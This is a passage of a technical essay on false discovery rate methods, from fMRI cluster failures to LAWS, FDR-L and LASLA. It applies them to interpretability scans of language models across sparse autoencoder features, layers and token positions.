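| 15 mm | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 20 mm | 0.05 | Less than 0.000001 |

The curves barely differ at 5 mm, so checking only adjacent voxels could miss the problem. The long tail may also explain why the 0.01 cutoff did worse. A looser cutoff produces larger clusters, and their size depends more on correlation at long distances.

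The software also assumed that noise was equally smooth throughout the brain. In reality smoothness varied, and false clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline, and least often in white matter.

### Corrections and replies

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson's original article implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies, but they soon withdrew that implication. The corrected text, reproduced in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to the interpretation of weakly significant results. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), they estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting, cluster tests with a voxel cutoff of 0.01.

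Many headlines blamed a software bug. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) quotes one from Wired: "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". AFNI did have a bug, but it had little effect. In an example that *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017) cites, fixing it reduced the error rate from 31.0% to 27.1%.

The article's abstract warned of error rates "up to 70%", a figure that came from the single worst combination of settings. Cox and colleagues called this emphasis "unnecessarily alarmist", and Eklund and colleagues agreed that it had given too pessimistic a view. The figure is the chance of at least one false finding in a study with no real effects, though it is easily mistaken for the share of published findings that are false.

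Flandin and Friston (2016), two of SPM's developers, defended their method in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*. They noted that the theory behind cluster tests is an approximation that holds only for strict voxel cutoffs, and they found acceptable error rates when comparing two groups with a cutoff of 0.001. They also questioned whether the resting scans were null. Everyone had the same imaginary schedule, so any shared fluctuation, such as one caused by the scanner settling, could match the schedule and produce a consistent response.

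Eklund and colleagues responded by giving each person a different random schedule, and the error rates did not fall. They also found that some resting scans broke the assumption of no consistent response. In data from Oulu in Finland, the signal near a large vein at the top of the brain matched the imaginary schedules in many people. This affected tests on a single group, where even the permutation test had error rates of up to 40%. Removing such artefacts and using two-sided tests brought the permutation test's error rate to about 5% at all three sites. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's standard cluster test, which still used the wrong correlation curve.

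The neuroscientist Scott Slotnick objected that a resting brain is active and so cannot supply null data. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that the same long tail appears in the noise left over from task studies and in scans of phantoms, the inanimate objects used to test scanners. They had also split people who performed the same task into two random groups and found the same error rates as with people at rest. This is strong evidence, because the two groups should not differ however active their brains are.

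### Replacing each p-value with a local median

Finding a significant cluster does not show which of its voxels responded. Zhang, Fan and Yu (2011), in *Multiple testing via FDRL for large-scale imaging data*, proposed FDR-L, which uses neighbouring p-values but makes a decision at each location. It replaces each p-value with the median of that p-value and its neighbours, then chooses a cutoff for the medians.

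A small median is stronger evidence than a single p-value of the same size. The median of five independent null p-values falls below 0.05 with probability 0.0012. To avoid relying on independence, FDR-L estimates the distribution of null medians from the data. Null medians should be about as common above 0.95 as below 0.05, so the number of medians above 0.95 is an estimate of how many null medians are below 0.05.

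In the ten-unit example, suppose each neighbourhood contains a unit and the two units on each side of it. Unit 8 has a p-value of 0.022, but the median p-value in its neighbourhood is 0.50, so FDR-L would drop it. Unit 6 has a p-value of 0.70, but its neighbourhood median is 0.040 because units 4, 5 and 8 have small p-values. The median of five independent null p-values would be that small only about 6 times in 10,000, so FDR-L would report unit 6 despite its high p-value, whereas LAWS left it out. An FDR-L finding is therefore better read as a claim about the neighbourhood than about the unit itself.

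Zhang and colleagues tested FDR-L on a simulated brain scan with 91 active voxels and a target of 0.05. They compared it with Storey's procedure, using two versions of their own test statistic and the statistics from AFNI and FSL:

| Test statistic | Storey: voxels reported | Storey: share false | FDR-L: voxels reported | FDR-L: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, first version | 276 | 70% | 82 | 0% |
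| Own, second version | 870 | 90% | 90 | 0% |
| AFNI | 16 | 56% | 2 | 50% |
| FSL | 6 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

A false share of 70% at a target of 5% suggests that the p-values were wrong, so the first two rows are weaker evidence for using neighbours than they appear. The published rates imply about 24,000 null voxels. With 276 findings, the p-value cutoff would have been about 0.0006, which should have let through about 14 nulls, but 193 passed. FDR-L could remove these false findings because they were scattered. It would have more trouble with errors that neighbours share. Both procedures did worse in another simulation with more strongly correlated noise.

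Zhang and colleagues also analysed a real scan of one person viewing emotional images. At a target of 0.001, the conventional procedure found more small, scattered groups of voxels, while FDR-L found larger clusters. They considered the scattered voxels more likely to be false. That is plausible, but FDR-L takes medians, which tends to produce clusters whether or not they are real.

### More findings on unlabelled data

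Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they applied STRAW to ADHD-200, a public collection of brain scans for research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They compared 78 people with the disorder and 116 without it. At each of 40,461 locations, they measured the share of the signal's fluctuation that was slow (0.01 to 0.08 cycles per second) and ran a two-sample t-test. At a target of 0.05, STRAW reported 735 locations and LAWS reported 580.

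Wang and colleagues take the longer list as a sign that STRAW is more effective. But nobody knows which of the 40,461 locations truly differ between the groups, so nobody can count the errors in either list. If both procedures met their target exactly, about 29 of the 580 findings and 37 of the 735 would be false. STRAW would also report 735 findings if it found the same 580 locations plus 155 that don't differ, but then a quarter of its list would be false.

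STRAW's search over k also favours long lists, so a high count is partly a result of its design. Its findings were more tightly grouped than those of LAWS, but correlated noise also forms groups. A more informative check, which Wang and colleagues do not report, would be to shuffle the diagnoses among the 194 people many times and see how often each procedure still reported a finding.

### Null data for networks

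Eklund and colleagues' method is easy to apply to networks. In the GPT-2 scan, a researcher could take the 239 prompts that the model got right, randomly label 61 of them as failures, and run the whole analysis. Over 1,000 repetitions, a procedure with a target of 0.05 should report at least one finding in about 50 runs or fewer. A much higher number would show that its p-values or its treatment of dependence were wrong.

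Such a check can also show that a method is too cautious. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) used the Oulu scans to compare two versions of a method for estimating how much of a cluster is real. The permutation version made some errors but stayed within its target. The standard version usually had an error rate of zero, which suggests that it could detect more without exceeding its target.

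The check covers only scans with nothing to find, a case that the LAWS theorems exclude, so it cannot measure the FDR when real signals raise the weights of nearby nulls. The brain-imaging results also show that the error rate on null data need not translate simply into an FDR. Using real task data and the 0.01 voxel cutoff, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada found that a cluster needed a familywise-corrected p-value below 0.00001 to survive FDR control at 0.05. Eklund and colleagues warned that this limit would change with the software, the scanner settings, the smoothing and the number of people.

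They saw only two ways to re-evaluate an old study, by reanalysing its data or by applying a new threshold to its full map of test statistics. Network researchers can make the second easy by publishing the statistics for all features, including those that missed the cutoff. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for brain images, with significant regions highlighted and weaker results faded, partly because a response of exactly zero seems unlikely anywhere in grey matter. If the same is true of a network's features, a long enough scan could reject almost every null hypothesis, and the size of each effect would matter more than whether it is significant.

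Voxels have physical positions, so brain imaging researchers knew the distance between any two of them before collecting data, and could plot correlation against millimetres to see where the software's assumption failed. For sparse features, a researcher must first choose a measure of distance, such as cosine similarity, and correlation in the noise may not depend on it. Some fMRI noise comes from the scanner, and so appears even in phantoms, but a network with fixed weights and no randomness in its computation produces the same activations whenever it reads the same prompt. The noise in a scan of a network therefore comes from the choice of prompts, and a correlation curve measured on one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

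## Do similar units and features share signals?

Spatial weights help only if nearby hypotheses tend to be signals together. In a network, whether they do depends on how the researcher measures distance.

### Neuron numbers are arbitrary

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input and contributes one term to a sum. The order of the terms does not affect the output, so nothing in training favors placing similar neurons next to each other.

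Running LAWS along this numbering would do harm. Suppose 5% of a layer's neurons are signals and the kernel averages equally over 100 consecutive neurons. Those 100 are in effect a random sample of the layer, so the estimates of π(s) scatter around 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. About 30% of the estimates are negative, which makes it almost impossible for LAWS to report those neurons.

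Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, are an exception. Each unit in a convolutional layer has a position in the image and responds to a small patch around it. The patches of adjacent units overlap, so these units tend to share both signals and noise. The layer also has many channels, each of which responds to a different pattern, and their numbering is as arbitrary as that of neurons.

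### Language models with a spatial layout

A few researchers have trained language models whose units do have positions. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) placed the units in each layer of a model about the size of GPT-2 small at random on a 28 by 28 grid. They then trained the model both to predict text and to make the activations of nearby units correlate. After training, they used a t-test to compare each unit's responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words, and applied BH at 0.05 across all layers. The units that responded differently to real sentences formed clusters on the grid.

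They also compared responses to verbs and nouns, and used Moran's I to measure how clustered the differences were. This statistic is close to 1 when neighbours have nearly equal values and close to 0 when their values are unrelated. They compared the model with the same model trained without the spatial penalty, and with the model from *Topoformer* (2025), which gets its layout from local connections between units.

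| Model | Moran's I, single units | Moran's I after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model without the spatial penalty | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The smoothing imitated an fMRI scanner, which blends the activity of neighbouring neurons. Smoothing raised Moran's I to 0.60 even in the model with no meaningful layout, so a researcher who smooths activations before testing will see clusters in any network.

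None of Topoformer's units reached significance in a test with concrete verbs and nouns, yet Moran's I was 0.60. Very weak signals might cluster like this, but so would pure noise if neighbouring units have correlated activations.

TopoLM gives better evidence of real clusters. Its Moran's I was 0.80 for concrete words and only 0.23 for abstract ones. If neighbouring units share about as much noise in both tests, noise explains at most 0.23 of the 0.80, and most of the clustering for concrete words comes from real differences. The layout lowered the model's score on a grammar benchmark by five percentage points but raised it by three on a set of language-understanding tasks. Researchers mostly want to study models that weren't trained this way, and for those they need another kind of distance.

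### Do features that occur together point the same way?

Three obvious measures of distance between sparse features are the angle between their directions, how often they are active together, and how similar their effects on the output are. Bricken and colleagues found that related features, such as those for Arabic script, have small angles between them, and conjectured that this is because such features have similar effects on what the model predicts next.

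But the three distances can disagree. When Bricken and colleagues matched an Arabic feature in one model with its counterpart in another, the two features' activations correlated at 0.91, but their effects on next-token predictions correlated at only 0.23. Disagreements like this were widespread.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that occur together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block of 256 tokens. They grouped the features once by co-occurrence, using the phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no variables), and once by the angles between their directions. Then they measured how well the two groupings agreed.

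The null hypothesis was that co-occurring features are spread uniformly through the space of directions, which was simulated by shuffling the labels of the angle-based groups. The real agreement between the angle-based groups and the co-occurrence groups was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average. In another test, a classifier predicted a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, and did 74 standard deviations better than with random directions.

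These figures rule out chance, but they don't show how strong the association is, because with 16,000 features even a weak one can be extremely significant. The groups were also very large. When there were only two, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. Kernel estimates depend on a feature's closest neighbours, so it is more relevant that features with small angles between them had higher phi coefficients than random pairs. This difference was smaller in the first layer than in layer 12.

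### Features that divide up a continuous concept

Angles are less useful for finding the small groups of features that represent one concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts with a natural order, such as temperature, years and days of the week. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vector moves along a curve as the concept's value changes, and each sparse feature covers a stretch of that curve. For years, some features respond to a particular decade and others to a particular final digit.

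Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and tested which of five similarity measures would sort the nine into the right groups. The angle between the features' directions and the correlation between their activations both failed. Two other measures worked well. One was the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, a tool from physics that gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than their individual rates and their links to other features would predict, and negative if they are active together less often.

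The test was small, with only nine features chosen with the help of labels, but arithmetic suggests one reason correlation failed. Suppose a feature for Monday and a feature for Tuesday are each active on 2% of tokens and never together. Their correlation is only −0.02, almost the same as for two unrelated features. Their coupling would be strongly negative, because it depends on the ratio of how often they are active together to how often they would be by chance. A strong negative coupling is as useful for finding neighbours as a strong positive one.

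### Splitting

The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The one with 16,384 features had many more. This is feature splitting, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines as replacing a broad feature with narrower ones that together cover the same inputs and hardly overlap.

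Splitting does not necessarily reveal anything about the network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed set of 1,000 features scored better on the usual training objective than the best set of two. When Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on the puzzle about John and Mary, they found one yes-or-no fact about the position of the names spread over at least ten features, most of them active on separate small sets of prompts.

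Neighbours could help most with splitting, which weakens each test. Suppose 150 of a scan's 300 prompts are in French, and fifty features each respond to a different three of the French prompts. Three active prompts are all French or all non-French by chance about one time in four, so each feature has an exact p-value of about 0.25 and BH would report none of them. Fifty such features in one neighbourhood would still be overwhelming evidence of a signal, because about three quarters of null features this sparse would be active on both French and other prompts.

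Splitting also changes what a false discovery rate means. One of Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. If a scan reports 100 of these and five nulls, its FDP is 4.8%. A researcher who counts the 100 as one finding has six findings, five of them false. The same scan with a smaller autoencoder might report one feature for "the" and have a very different FDP.

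### Absorption

Splitting can leave a concept with no general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this in features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. In Gemma-2-2b, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", which had its own feature.

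The training penalty explains why. An autoencoder could represent "short" by activating both the S feature and the "short" feature, or by adding the S direction to the direction of "short" and activating only the "short" feature. Both reconstruct the activation equally well, but the second has a lower penalty because it needs one active feature instead of two. Shi and colleagues report that absorption affected up to about 35% of cases in tests on first letters, and increased with the number of features and with sparsity.

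In a scan for words beginning with S, the "short" feature is a signal because it is active only on such words. If the S direction and the original "short" direction were perpendicular and equally strong, their sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the S direction. The measured value was 0.12, so the angle is almost no evidence that the feature is related to S. Its closest neighbours may well be features for "brief" and "long", which are nulls in this scan. If π(s) is 0.01 at the feature's location, LAWS multiplies its p-value by 99.

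The theorems for LAWS assume that π(s) changes smoothly with location. This seems plausible for a topic such as chemistry when distance is the angle between directions. It seems unlikely for a property such as a word's first letter, because words with similar meanings often start with different letters. No single distance can be right for every property a researcher might scan for.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change individual features. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of features matched a feature from a second training run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In another experiment, the unstable features mostly lay within the same small group of dimensions each time, although their individual directions differed. A finding about a neighbourhood may therefore be easier to reproduce than one about a single feature in it.

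### Correlated activations mean correlated errors

Features that are active together are likely to be linked to the same properties, so co-activation seems a natural measure of distance for a scan. But these features also share noise, and a short calculation gives the amount.

Take two features, a and b, that are both nulls, and suppose that whether the model fails on a prompt is independent of their activations. The labels "failed" and "successful" might then as well have been dealt out at random. Let Tₐ be the difference between the mean activation of a on the n₁ failed prompts and on the n₀ successful ones, and define T_b in the same way. Over all the ways of dealing out the labels,

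Cov(Tₐ, T_b) = (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) × S_ab

where S_ab is the covariance between the two features' activations over all the prompts. The variance of Tₐ is the same factor times S_aa, the variance of a's activations, and likewise for b. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances cancels the factor:

Corr(Tₐ, T_b) = S_ab / √(S_aa × S_bb)

The right-hand side is the correlation between the activations. The result is exact for differences in means and approximate for t-statistics, which are those differences divided by an estimated standard error.

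Suppose feature a has a z-value of 3 by chance, which is a p-value of 0.003. The probability that b also has a p-value below 0.05 then depends on how strongly their activations correlate:

| Activation correlation | Chance that null b has a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 96% |

Real effects spread in much the same way. If a is linked to failure, and b is linked to failure only through a, then b's expected z-value is roughly a's expected z-value times the correlation between their activations. If that correlation is 0.5 and a's expected z-value is 6, then b's is about 3. The null for b is then false, because b's mean activation really differs between failed and successful prompts.

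A co-activation distance therefore places signals close together, as LAWS requires, but it does the same for nulls that share errors.

The fifty French features don't have this problem. Each is active on 1% of the prompts and no two overlap, so the correlation between any two is about −0.01 and their errors are almost independent. Neighbours are most useful when they respond to the same property on different prompts. A distance based on co-activation would not identify these features as neighbours, but one based on angles or strong negative couplings might. Bhalla and colleagues found that features for the same concept in Llama partly overlapped, so real features will often fall between the two cases.

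### Weights from a table of distances

LASLA, the procedure by Liang and colleagues, can use any of these distances. They tested 5,000 genetic markers for a link to type 2 diabetes and calculated the distance between two markers from r, their correlation in the general population. At a target false discovery rate of 0.05, BH selected 128 markers and LASLA selected 184. Many of the additional ones formed clusters of correlated markers.

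This is the genetic equivalent of a co-activation distance. The same calculation as for features shows that the test statistics of two null markers have a correlation of about r, so the closest markers share the most noise. Liang and colleagues estimated r from a separate population, which kept chance patterns in the diabetes data from affecting the distances, but the errors of neighbouring markers were still correlated. Many of the extra markers may be real, but the number of discoveries isn't evidence that they are.

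LASLA counts large p-values around each hypothesis, and one of its conditions is that the variance of this weighted count is at most a constant times what it would be if the tests were independent. If the activations in a neighbourhood all have correlations of about 0.5 with one another, the variance is about 11 times the independent value with 100 neighbours and about 101 times with 1,000. The condition therefore fails if the number of such neighbours keeps growing, because the ratio eventually exceeds any constant.

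Liang and colleagues tested LASLA with correlated noise in their supplement. They divided 1,000 hypotheses into blocks of 100 and gave the noise within each block a correlation of up to 0.8. LASLA kept the FDR at or below its target. However, they generated the distances separately from the noise, so two hypotheses were closer on average if both were signals or both were nulls, but not if their noise was correlated. The simulation therefore leaves out the case that matters most for co-activation, in which hypotheses with correlated noise are also closer together. With a different pattern of very strong correlations, the FDR rose above the target, and a larger bandwidth reduced it.

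Shared noise could mislead LASLA more than LAWS, because LASLA also estimates the distribution of test statistics around each hypothesis. Suppose shared noise gives a group of nulls z-values centred on 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The estimated local density at 2.4 is then about 0.57, compared with 0.022 for nulls in general. Even if LASLA estimated π(s) as zero, its lfdr at 2.4 would be only 0.022/0.57, or about 0.04.

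Angles also cause a practical difficulty. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. If the features' directions were roughly random, nearly all pairs would be about the same distance apart. LASLA's rescaling would stretch these distances by a factor of about 28 to match the spread of the test statistics. With a bandwidth of 0.14, which is typical for 24,576 test statistics, a neighbour would need a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to fall within two bandwidths. If a feature had no near-duplicate, almost all the weight would go to its nearest neighbour. A researcher could avoid this by setting the bandwidth by hand or by replacing the distances with ranks.

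### Distances that don't depend on the results

A researcher can fix any of these distances before testing:

| Distance | Where it can come from | Noise shared by close features |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between directions | The autoencoder's weights | Varies |
| Activation correlation | Ordinary text | High |
| Ising coupling | A large amount of ordinary text | High if positive, low if strongly negative |
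| Similarity of output effects | The model's weights, or separate runs of the model | Varies |

Correlations in ordinary text may differ from those in the scan's prompts. One can also calculate distances from the prompts, as long as the calculation doesn't use the labels. Shuffling the labels would then change the p-values but not the distances.

Fixing the distance in advance keeps the p-values from affecting which features count as neighbours, but a feature's p-value can still share noise with those of its neighbours. One possible remedy is to use the angle as the distance and exclude from each feature's average any neighbour whose activations have a correlation above, say, 0.2 with its own. A scan with 300 prompts is large enough to estimate these correlations. The rule would keep the fifty French features as each other's neighbours and remove most near-duplicates. The remaining neighbours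 could still share noise with one another, which would make the average less reliable than their number suggests. A researcher should test the rule on data without signals before relying on it.

### When most features are signals

The property tested in the GPT-2 scan was narrow, and 146 of the 24,576 features (0.6%) passed Holm's procedure. Broad properties can involve far more features. Li and colleagues found two groups of roughly equal size, one for code and mathematics and the other for English text. In a scan that compared code with English prose, features in both groups would probably differ in mean activation. Signals would then be common everywhere, and π(s) would vary too little for neighbours to add much information.

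Sentiment is likely to behave similarly. A feature for the word "refund" might be active in 2.4% of negative reviews and 2.0% of positive ones. It doesn't represent sentiment, but its null hypothesis is false because the two rates differ. With 300 reviews, half of them negative, its expected z-value is 0.24 and the scan would almost certainly miss it, but with 100,000 reviews its expected z-value is 4.3. A scan for a broad property can therefore report more features as the number of prompts grows, until the list includes most of the autoencoder's features.

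BH remains valid when signals are common, but other methods depend more on nulls being plentiful. LASLA's theorems require nulls to remain at least a fixed fraction of the hypotheses. Efron judges correlated noise from the histogram's central peak, which works only if the peak is mostly nulls, because many weak signals would also widen it. LAWS would require very little evidence to call a feature a signal where nearly all features are signals.

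A stricter null would make signals rare again. Deng and colleagues tested for ozone declines above a set size. A researcher could similarly count a feature as a null unless its activation rate differs between positive and negative reviews by more than one percentage point. The "refund" feature would then be a null no matter how many reviews the scan used.

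## Dependence across layers and token positions

Unlike sparse features, layers and token positions come in a fixed order, so a researcher can scan them without choosing a measure of distance. Although this seems to make them the best case in a network for LAWS and similar methods, neighbouring layers are so alike that testing them separately is often close to repeating the same test, and information moves along layers and positions in only one direction.

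### The residual stream is a running sum

Each layer of a language model like GPT-2 has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called an MLP then works on each position separately. *MoRFI* (2026) writes the two steps as follows, with h for the residual stream (a rescaling of each part's input is left out here):

b = h + Attention(h), then new h = b + MLP(b)

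Both parts add to the vector rather than replace it. After layer 20, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the 20 layers have added. Layer 5's contribution is still there unless a later layer cancels it.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the layers are within each of sixteen language models. They ran 10,000 passages through each model and scored each pair of layers from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two layers arrange the passages the same way. Adjacent layers averaged between 0.86 and 0.99. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between adjacent late layers.

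For a scan, the correlation of a single unit's activations across layers matters more. If a unit is null at two layers, its two test statistics correlate about as strongly as its activations do. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded every unit of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B twice per layer. Correlations between successive recordings of the same unit were typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

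Gahtan and colleagues condense the similarities into one number, the effective depth:

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) × ϱ(k))

Here L is the number of layers, ϱ(k) is the average similarity of layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. Statisticians use the same formula to calculate how many independent observations a correlated series is equivalent to. For the five models with 32 layers, the result was between 1.09 and 1.54. Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking this as a literal count, because the layers of a trained model don't meet the formula's assumptions. A layer can also add something important while leaving most of the vector unchanged, so the low values don't mean that most layers do nothing.

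The running sum alone produces most of this similarity. If each layer added a vector of the same size, unrelated to the others, the similarity of layers 16 and 17 would be 16/17, or 0.94, and a 32-layer model would have an effective depth of 1.94. Models with random weights had effective depths in the same low range as trained ones. Similarity between adjacent layers is therefore poor evidence that training has placed related signals in them.

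Sparse features also persist across layers, at least after the first. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched features between adjacent layers, counting a cosine similarity of 0.3 as a match. In GPT-2 small, 87% of the features in the first layer had no match in the second, but in later layers 60–70% of features carried over to the next layer. In the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, fewer than 5% changed. A missing match may not mean that information was lost, because separately trained autoencoders can divide the same information differently.

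### One signal and 21 discoveries

A layer sweep runs a test, such as training a probe, at every layer. The results often resemble those in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where probes sorted questions into six levels of difficulty. Accuracy was well above chance in the earliest layers, because the probes could infer the difficulty from the wording. It rose with depth and then plateaued, which the paper attributes to the residual stream preserving the information. In a sweep like this, the null hypothesis of chance accuracy is false at every layer.

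Suppose that in a 32-layer model only layer 12 writes the property. The researcher tests one direction, the same at every layer, for a difference between prompts with and without the property. Every layer adds independent noise of equal size along that direction, and layer 12 also adds the signal. The signal stays at full strength while the noise builds up, so the expected z-value falls with the square root of depth:

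| Layer | Expected z-value | p-value at that z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 0 | – |
| 12 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 |
| 16 | 4.3 | 0.00001 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 0.0004 |
| 32 | 3.1 | 0.002 |

In a typical scan, BH at a target of 0.05 would report all 21 layers from 12 to 32. All 21 findings would be correct, but they would come from a single event in the network.

As with split features, the repeated findings make the FDP look better than it is. If layers 3 to 5 also got small p-values by chance, the list would have 24 layers, 3 of them nulls, and its FDP would be 12.5%. But a reader would probably see two findings, one in the early layers and one in the late layers, and the early one would be false.

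The local signal probability π(s) is 0 up to layer 11 and 1 from layer 12 on, a jump that the LAWS theorems exclude. Even if a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of two layers could average the true values, it would give 0.22 at layer 10, 0.40 at layer 11 and 0.60 at layer 12. LAWS would then report layer 11 if that layer's p-value were below about 0.035, almost the same threshold as BH's (0.034). LAWS would be much stricter about layers 1 to 8, which would prevent some false findings. But it wouldn't help to decide whether the signal starts at layer 11 or 12, which is usually what a layer sweep is for.

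In a real scan, LAWS would have to estimate these values from very little information. If the indicators of whether each layer's p-value exceeds τ have a correlation of 0.6 between one layer and the next, five neighbouring layers provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

### A layer, a run or an onset

A discovery in a layer sweep could mean that the property is readable at one particular layer, that it is readable throughout a run of layers, or that it first becomes readable at some layer (its onset). None of these shows that a layer computes the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the inference from "readable" to "computed" among the field's common errors.

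Because the layers are ordered, the researcher can test for the onset by working backwards from the last layer, testing each layer at 0.05 and stopping at the first one that is not significant. This needs no correction for multiple tests. A false rejection can occur only if the procedure rejects the first true null it reaches, which is layer 11 in the example, and that happens at most 5% of the time however strongly the layers correlate. If the procedure stops after rejecting layer 12, the researcher can report that the property is readable from layer 12 onwards, though it might also be readable earlier. If the signal has faded by the last layer, the search can end at once, which would happen about one time in seven in the example.

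Working backwards also assumes that a property stays readable once it appears. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found an exception in Gemma-2-2B. Between layers 6 and 14, probe scores for a concept labelled "reasoning" fell below their first-layer level, then recovered at layer 15. A backward search could stop at layer 15 and miss any signal before the dip. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes concepts as forming in a sequence of regions at different depths, so listing each run of layers where a concept is readable may be more accurate than reporting a single onset.

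To find out which layer writes the property, the researcher can test what each layer adds to the stream instead of the running total. In the example, the expected z-value is then about 17 at layer 12 and 0 at every other layer, because the noise from other layers drops out. Layers are harder to separate in real networks, because Gahtan and colleagues found that the updates of different layers also resemble each other, and a later layer can read the property from the stream and write it again.

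Another option is to merge the copies before testing. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once, so one feature can represent a pattern that persists through all of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this removes duplicate features. A scan could then test one hypothesis per crosscoder feature, and each discovery would refer to the whole pattern.

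### Information moves forward through a text

Positions can only serve as hypotheses if position 10 means the same thing in every prompt, as it can when all prompts follow one template. Suppose two versions of the puzzle about John and Mary differ only in whether John or Mary gives away the drink. GPT-2's attention is causal, so the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The two versions therefore produce identical activations at every layer for all positions before the name that differs, and those positions are certain to be null.

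A symmetric kernel ignores this and gives the positions just before the name some of the credit for the signals after it. A one-sided kernel averages only over a position and the ones before it. With a bandwidth of two tokens and a signal that persists after the name, the two kernels give these averages of the true π(s):

| Position | True π(s) | Symmetric kernel | One-sided kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
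| Two before the name | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| One before | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The name | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| One after | 1 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Two after | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The one-sided kernel produces no errors before the name, but it responds more slowly once the signal begins, giving the name itself a LAWS weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5. In this design the researcher knows where the prompts diverge and can leave out the earlier positions. One-sided kernels are more useful when the point of divergence varies or is unknown. In ordinary text a signal can also appear before the word it concerns, because the model may predict "Tower" as soon as it has processed "Eiffel".

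The right bandwidth differs between features. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the residual stream stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature activates, and found large differences. They then trained autoencoders in which each feature keeps a running state:

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × new activation

This is a one-sided kernel, and the autoencoder learns a separate bandwidth for each feature. A λ of 0.9 averages over roughly 10 tokens, and the maximum of 0.999 over roughly 1,000. Most features averaged over short spans and a few over very long ones. The slowest features carried information about the subject of the text, so a wide kernel suits them, whereas a feature for a single word would need a narrow one.

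Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that activations at different token positions stay correlated over longer distances in deeper layers. In a small model they trained on artificial text built from nested units of two, four, eight and more tokens, the correlation dropped in steps at the ends of these units instead of fading smoothly as a Gaussian kernel assumes.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in two language models, the correlation between two activations depended on their position in the text as well as the distance between them, so one correlation curve does not fit a whole text. The activations also occupied steadily more dimensions further into the text. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. In a model with 2,304 units, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 random vectors would account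 for about 22%, so most of the 80% is not automatic. A bandwidth or noise correlation measured near the start of a text may therefore be wrong later on.

### Tokens are not independent observations

In most scans, each feature is a hypothesis, and the tokens are the observations used to compute its p-value. If the test ignores dependence between tokens, every p-value can be wrong. Dependence between features is a different problem, because each p-value can still be correct by itself.

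The same parts of a network can play either role. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined whether two properties of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, were related, with the heads as the observations. Heads in one layer share their inputs, so the paper warns that counting each as separate evidence would exaggerate significance.

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. The same adjustment applies to correlated neighbours in a kernel average.

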